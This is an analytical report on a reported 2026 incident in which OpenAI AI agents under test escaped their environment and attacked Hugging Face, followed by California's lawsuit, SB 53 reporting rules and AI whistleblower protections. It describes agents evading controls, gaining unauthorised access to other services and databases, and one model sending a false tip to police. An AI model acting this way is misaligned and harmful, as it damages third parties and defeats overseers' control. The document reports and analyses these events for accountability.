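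Bonta and OpenAI disagree about how the company learned of the attack. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says in its posts that its security team found the activity internally and that the company then notified Hugging Face. Both accounts may be partly right. OpenAI's alert concerned its own systems, and Hugging Face's public disclosure three days earlier probably helped OpenAI make the connection. The messages between the two companies would show who contacted whom first.

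Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July is unusually good evidence because the company wrote it before learning that OpenAI was involved, and so had no reason to protect or accuse OpenAI. Hugging Face's later technical timeline is more detailed but less independent, since OpenAI contributed to it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the timeline covers about 17,600 actions. According to an extract in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from the agents' logs. A victim without such logs, or without a security team able to analyse them, could have reported much less.

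Hugging Face could prove that an attack had happened, but even these records didn't show whose agents were responsible. The public learned that from OpenAI, which had the records needed to link the agents to the attack.

### Which statements the facts contradict

| What OpenAI stated | What became known | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its benchmarks run in a "highly isolated environment" (21 July) | Agents under test reached the internet and attacked another company | Contradicted as a description of how the environment worked, though it may describe the design |
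| The test gave models no direct internet access (28 July) | The agents got access indirectly | Consistent with the facts |
| Its review so far had found nothing else as severe or as large (28 July) | The press later reported other intrusions | Undecided, because the statement covered only the review up to that date |
| Before the attack it monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents (26 August) | It did not run these monitors on the tests involved | Undecided, because the statement does not cover those tests |
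| It kept experimental tests under constant oversight (Bonta's paraphrase, undated) | The same gap in monitoring | Contradicted if OpenAI said this about all its tests |

The last row matters most for the state's case. OpenAI has admitted that its monitors were not running, so the state does not need to prove this from logs. It still has to find out what OpenAI had promised.

OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it applies to its products. It says it did so to measure the models' full hacking ability, because a model that refuses dangerous requests would score lower. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Accurate measurement is a reasonable argument for removing refusals but a weak one for leaving out monitors, since monitoring a model need not change its score.

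OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitor using what it learned from the attack. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the team that noticed the agents in May did not prevent what followed. An outside inspection published in October found further gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

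### More incidents, then subpoenas

In its July updates, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, cites press reports of further cases. According to these reports, AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

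Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. IT之家's *加州检察长向OpenAI发出传票，调查AI网络安全风险* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, had asked OpenAI for information about the attack, and that the FTC was investigating the AI industry.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of them (27/80 ≈ 34%).

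That comparison is uncertain because OpenAI may have used a broader definition when answering the state, and many of the 80 incidents may have been brief escapes that harmed nobody. The total could also be too low, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. An investigator can use a subpoena to learn about incidents that no victim noticed, but still depends on the company to search its records and hand over the results, at least until a court intervenes.

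### The attorney general's complaint

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI has confirmed some of the facts behind these allegations, including that there were early signs.

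The case has two grounds under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to. This test is close to the FTC's, and it makes the exact wording of OpenAI's assurances important. The state can also argue that testing dangerous models without adequate monitoring was unfair in itself.

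The other ground, public nuisance, does not depend on what OpenAI promised. It covers interference with rights that a community or a considerable number of people share, and California courts require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. This may be harder to prove because the agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, according to Xinhua. That is serious for those customers but affects few people, so Bonta relies heavily on future risk, arguing that any computer connected to the internet could be a target.

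*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted misleading marketing communications, and Johnson & Johnson's penalty came to $302 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices, and it asks for court orders to change how the company operates. Those orders could matter more than the fines, because a court could supervise OpenAI's compliance.

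OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical report, a separate independent report and stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta support his point that the problem is shared, but they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions. By early December, news reports had mentioned no ruling in the case.

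### Whether SB 53 required a report

Besides requiring safety frameworks, SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

| Incident that a developer must report | How the attack compares |
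|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury | Neither company reported such an injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Nothing disclosed comes close to the harm that SB 53 counts as catastrophic |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but neither company reported a death or injury |
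| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only the fourth row leaves much room for dispute. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. But bypassing a control isn't necessarily deceptive, and someone would also have to show that the agents' conduct increased the risk of a catastrophe. According to Pho, the state maintained that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

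A reporting duty would have made little difference to how quickly the public learned about this attack, because OpenAI announced its role the day after identifying it. It could have mattered more for incidents that no victim had noticed. However, SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. OpenAI wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. Constantin reports that the company also wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI's definition of such incidents covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would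 clearly qualify, but the false tip to the Philadelphia police probably would not, because sending a tip does not require breaking into anything.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argues that Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report certain safety incidents, including a critical failure of the controls on a model or a model acting without a user's request. The requirement applied only if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The state would still have had to decide whether a break-in at one company met that condition, but the duty to report would not have depended on anyone being injured.

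Both approaches depend on the developer recognising an incident. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents using the internet without permission, but the company did not treat this as a loss of control until July. If a law counts the reporting deadline only from when a company discovers an incident, a company with poor monitoring may have less to report. Requiring developers to monitor their tests, as OpenAI proposes, would partly address this, provided someone other than the developer checks that the monitors are running.

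## Whistleblowers at AI companies and the laws that protect them

OpenAI staff saw AI agents using the internet without permission about six weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face, but the public learned of this only when OpenAI disclosed it in August. Employees can often tell whether their company is keeping a promise long before an auditor or a court can, but they may lose their jobs and shares for saying so.

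### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Outsiders can't test such a promise because a model's answers and web traffic don't show how a company divides its chips among its teams.

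The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about six people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received close to 20%. They said OpenAI gave the team far less in its quarterly budgets and routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

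William Saunders, who had worked on the problem at OpenAI, gave a similar account under his own name. He told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed (Saunders, 2024).

A *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, gave the most specific figure. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its share at 1–2% of the company's compute, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

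### How the wording leaves room for dispute

OpenAI described its compute promise in two ways on the same page. At the top, it introduced the new team and dedicated 20% of its compute "to this effort". Further down, it dedicated the compute to solving superintelligence alignment over the next four years and said it expected many teams to contribute.

In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, five senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. OpenAI answered that it was still committed to giving 20% to safety research over multiple years (NDTV, 2024). It added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

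Kahn's sources said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. The table compares several interpretations of that figure with what the insiders reported. *C* is the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading | Due by May 2024 | Do the insiders' reports contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| The team gets 20% of *C* throughout the four years | 20% of *C* | Yes |
| The team gets 5% of *C* a year | Nearly 5% of *C* | Probably |
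| The team gets most of its share in the fourth year | Perhaps 1–2% of *C* | No, but OpenAI disbanded the team in the first year |
| All work on aligning superintelligence gets 20% of *C* by July 2027 | No definite amount | No |
| All safety work gets 20% of *C* over several years | No definite amount | No |

The second row includes the word "probably" because the 1–2% is a share of the company's compute, which may have grown after July 2023. If that compute had doubled, 2% of it would be 4% of *C*.

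*C* is fixed, so it becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the total grows. If OpenAI had ten times as much compute in 2027, 20% of *C* would be only 2% of the total. Someone who read that OpenAI was giving safety "20% of its computing resources" could easily expect ten times that amount.

OpenAI is right that the announcement mentioned many teams. But the announcement also described the Superalignment work as additional to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, so counting all safety research towards the 20% is a strained reading of the text. A reasonable reader would have expected the new team to receive most of the compute, and there is strong evidence that it did not.

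The same insiders can't confirm whether OpenAI kept the pledge under its broader reading. Members of a team know how much compute their team received, but may not know how much the rest of the company used for safety. Checking that would require the company-wide compute budget and an agreed definition of safety work. When OpenAI answered the senators about the pledge, it didn't say how much compute it had used so far.

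### The exit agreements

Kahn's sources had a reason to stay anonymous. At the time, OpenAI was making departing employees sign an agreement with a clause against criticising the company. If they broke the clause, or even acknowledged that it existed, OpenAI could take back their vested equity (shares they had already earned). OpenAI had also told employees that they would forfeit their equity if they refused to sign.

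The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused the terms, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would correct the paperwork.

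Leaked documents soon cast doubt on part of this reply. Altman had signed papers that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. He may not have read them closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew about the threat, but it does show that the chief executive had formally approved the power.

In July the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, alleging that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged employees from taking concerns to regulators. An SEC rule bars companies from impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, including through confidentiality agreements. On 1 August, Senator Grassley, a Republican who has long worked on whistleblower law, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's agreements (Grassley, 2024).

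OpenAI told employees that it would not cancel vested equity, whatever they had signed. In its reply to the five senators, it also said it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones, in which the company too promises not to criticise. The senators had also asked about the power to exclude people from the events at which they can sell shares in a private company. That power puts pressure on people because shares they can't sell are worth much less to them. OpenAI repeated that it had never cancelled vested equity, which doesn't answer the question.

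Few former employees criticised OpenAI in public before May 2024, but the agreements make this almost worthless as evidence that the company was keeping its promises. People who had signed would have had to stay silent whether or not it was, and they couldn't explain their silence.

### The right to warn, and why ordinary law fitted poorly

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

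The signers complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because these laws protect people who report illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. For example, California's general law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who tell a government agency or a manager about something they have reasonable cause to believe is illegal. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this law doesn't cover contractors, or employees who report a serious danger that breaks no law. New York's law does protect employees who report such dangers.

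A Superalignment researcher who took the team's budget to state officials in 2023 would have had to name a law that OpenAI was breaking by giving the team too little compute. Consumer-protection law might have been the best candidate, but few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's research budget. Leike told the *New Yorker* that the promise of compute was "a pretty effective retention tool", so it may have mattered more to OpenAI's staff than to its customers.

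### What changes when breaking a framework is illegal

SB 53 made it unlawful for a large developer to break its own safety framework, so the older law, section 1102.5, now covers much more. An employee who reports such a breach is reporting illegal conduct, so section 1102.5 protects the report. SB 53 expressly preserves that protection for staff outside its own special category.

The Midas Project, for example, could see only that OpenAI's system cards were missing risk tiers. An employee might know whether anyone had assigned the tiers, and would be legally protected in telling the Attorney General if they had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had broken its framework. LawAI points out that staff can now also correct a company's misleading statements about its framework, but only by telling the authorities.

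This gives a developer another reason to put few promises in its legal framework. A promise left out of the framework is harder to enforce, and employees who report that the company broke it have less protection. The 20% pledge would have this problem today unless OpenAI put it in the framework or another law covered it.

### SB 53, the EU and the federal bill

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules for reports about the AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
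|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | All employees who report violations; only "covered employees" who report catastrophic risks | Staff, contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as people who help them and relatives at risk of retaliation | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
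| Who can receive the report | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues who can investigate | The company, national authorities and the EU's AI Office | Congress, the US Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, and managers or colleagues who can investigate |
| Going public | No explicit protection | Protected under certain conditions | No explicit protection |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force since August 2026 | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |

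#### California

SB 53 mainly adds protection for employees who report dangers that are not illegal. The protection applies only to a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A court may have to decide how many people that includes. It could be a handful of people on a safety team or, as LawAI suggests, much of the company, since people who work on information security also help prevent the theft of model weights.

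The danger must also meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which for casualties is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. An employee who expects a model to cause 40 deaths would not qualify under this provision, and neither would one who expects hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. Few people can forecast harm from a new technology precisely enough to know whether it would meet this threshold, and an employee who isn't sure may say nothing.

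The OpenAI staff who saw agents using the internet in May 2026 would have been in this position. To rely on SB 53, they would have needed reasonable cause to believe there was a danger on that scale or a breach of the statute, such as a failure to follow OpenAI's framework. Unauthorised internet access by a few agents doesn't clearly amount to either.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The Assembly amended the bill on 5 September 2025, weeks before the governor signed it, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The criticism is fair for reports about catastrophic risks and for the contractors who often test models. But "illusion" is too strong for reports that a company broke its framework, because every employee who makes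 such a report is protected.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue under SB 53. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, so a lawsuit is a much greater deterrent than the fine.

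SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Any part of OpenAI's old exit terms that prevented such reports would now be unlawful. However, SB 53 doesn't stop a company from paying a departing employee not to criticise it to a newspaper.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel on 24 November 2025 where whistleblowers can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act. The EU's Whistleblower Directive did not protect people who report breaches of the Act until 2 August 2026, about eight months after the channel opened.

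The directive also protects people who go public if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities don't act in time. But it covers only breaches of the law, which leaves out some serious dangers. It would also likely help an engineer in Paris more than one in San Francisco, who could send a report to the AI Office but would probably have to rely on American law if fired.

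#### The federal bill

Senator Grassley and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day. Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no further action as of June 2026. If both houses don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

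The bill would protect contractors and offer reinstatement and double back pay to people who lose their jobs for reporting. It would also stop employers from using a confidentiality agreement to waive these rights. The most detailed analysis comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports the bill but wants it strengthened. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, identify several gaps:

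- The bill covers violations of federal law only, so someone who reports that a company broke SB 53 would need some other ground for protection. A broken privacy promise might qualify as a deceptive practice under the FTC Act.
- For dangers that are not illegal, an employee has to show that the company failed to "appropriately respond". Federal whistleblower law has no settled meaning for this phrase, and a company could point to almost any response as adequate.
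- People who test a company's models for an outside organisation may have no protection, because they are neither its employees nor its contractors. METR's unpaid evaluation of Mythos 5.1 is the kind of arrangement that could fall into this gap.
- The remedies don't explicitly include equity, which is what OpenAI had threatened to take away.

The second gap seems the most damaging because the employee would have to prove that the company handled the danger badly, often without access to the discussions about it.

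### Channels inside the company

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing. This should make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning.

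Anonymity may be hard to keep. If only ten people work on a particular risk, a manager can probably guess who reported it, and LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to find out. An employee needs only good faith to use the reporting channel, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" for their belief. Someone who is sincere but has little evidence could therefore use the channel properly without being protected.

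In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on how employees can raise concerns, but few other AI companies have made theirs public. An outsider with a copy of a company's policy can check whether it offers anonymity and which reports go to the board, but not whether managers follow it. An account from a former employee who raised a concern under the policy is better evidence of that.

### How much an insider's report proves

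An insider can know things that no outside test reveals. If Murati did say that the 20% pledge had never been realistic, her remark is evidence about what the company's leaders intended. Neither recorded traffic nor a system card could have provided that evidence. But readers know of the remark only through an account of a private conversation.

Several insiders who agree are more convincing than one, but how much more depends on whether they learned the facts separately. Let *B* mean that a company broke a promise and *K* that it kept it. After *n* independent reports *R*,

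odds of *B* after the reports = odds of *B* before × [P(*R* | *B*) / P(*R* | *K*)]ⁿ.

Suppose, for illustration, that an employee is four times as likely to report a breach if one occurred as if none had. Six independent reports would multiply the odds of a breach by 4⁶, or 4,096. If all six employees were repeating what one colleague had told them, their reports together would multiply the odds by only four. Kahn's six sources fall between these extremes, since they knew the same team but may have seen different budgets and rejected requests. The *New Yorker*'s four sources may include some of the same people, so counting ten separate sources could overstate the evidence.

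Memory and resentment can distort a report too. Five of Kahn's sources said the compute problems worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman. Another said they existed from the start. This disagreement makes it harder to tell whether the failed attempt to remove Altman made the problems worse, but all the sources agreed that the team never got close to 20%. People who had just seen their team dissolved had reason to be angry, but several risked their jobs or equity by talking, so they were less likely to make careless accusations.

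| What insiders reported | Supporting evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements threatened vested equity | The documents, and Altman's acknowledgement | Confirmed |
| The Superalignment team received far less than 20% | Leike's posts, Saunders's testimony and several anonymous accounts | Well supported, though without published budgets |
| Murati said the pledge had never been realistic | An account of one conversation | Plausible |
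| OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026 for raising concerns | The timing, and her denial of the company's reason | Unresolved |

In the last case, the executive lost her job within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing suggests retaliation, but it is also consistent with the company's account. Emails from before her objection might show which is true. SB 53's burden of proof might not help her, because her concerns as described are unlikely to meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. She might have to show that she had reported a violation of some other law.

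Confidentiality makes whistleblowers' reports harder to check. An employee who copies internal documents may break a contract, so journalists often get a description of a record instead of the record. The public also can't see whistleblower reports made under SB 53, or incident reports, though the Attorney General publishes an anonymised annual summary of the whistleblower reports. Its readers may learn how many employees came forward, but not which company they worked for or whether they were right.

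An employee can make a report easier to confirm by naming the record that would prove it. A claim that "management doesn't care about safety" gives an investigator little to look for. Suppose the employee says that the team's budget for one quarter was 2% of the company's chips, and identifies the spreadsheet that shows it. An auditor or a state official can then ask for that file and check the claim without relying on the employee's word.
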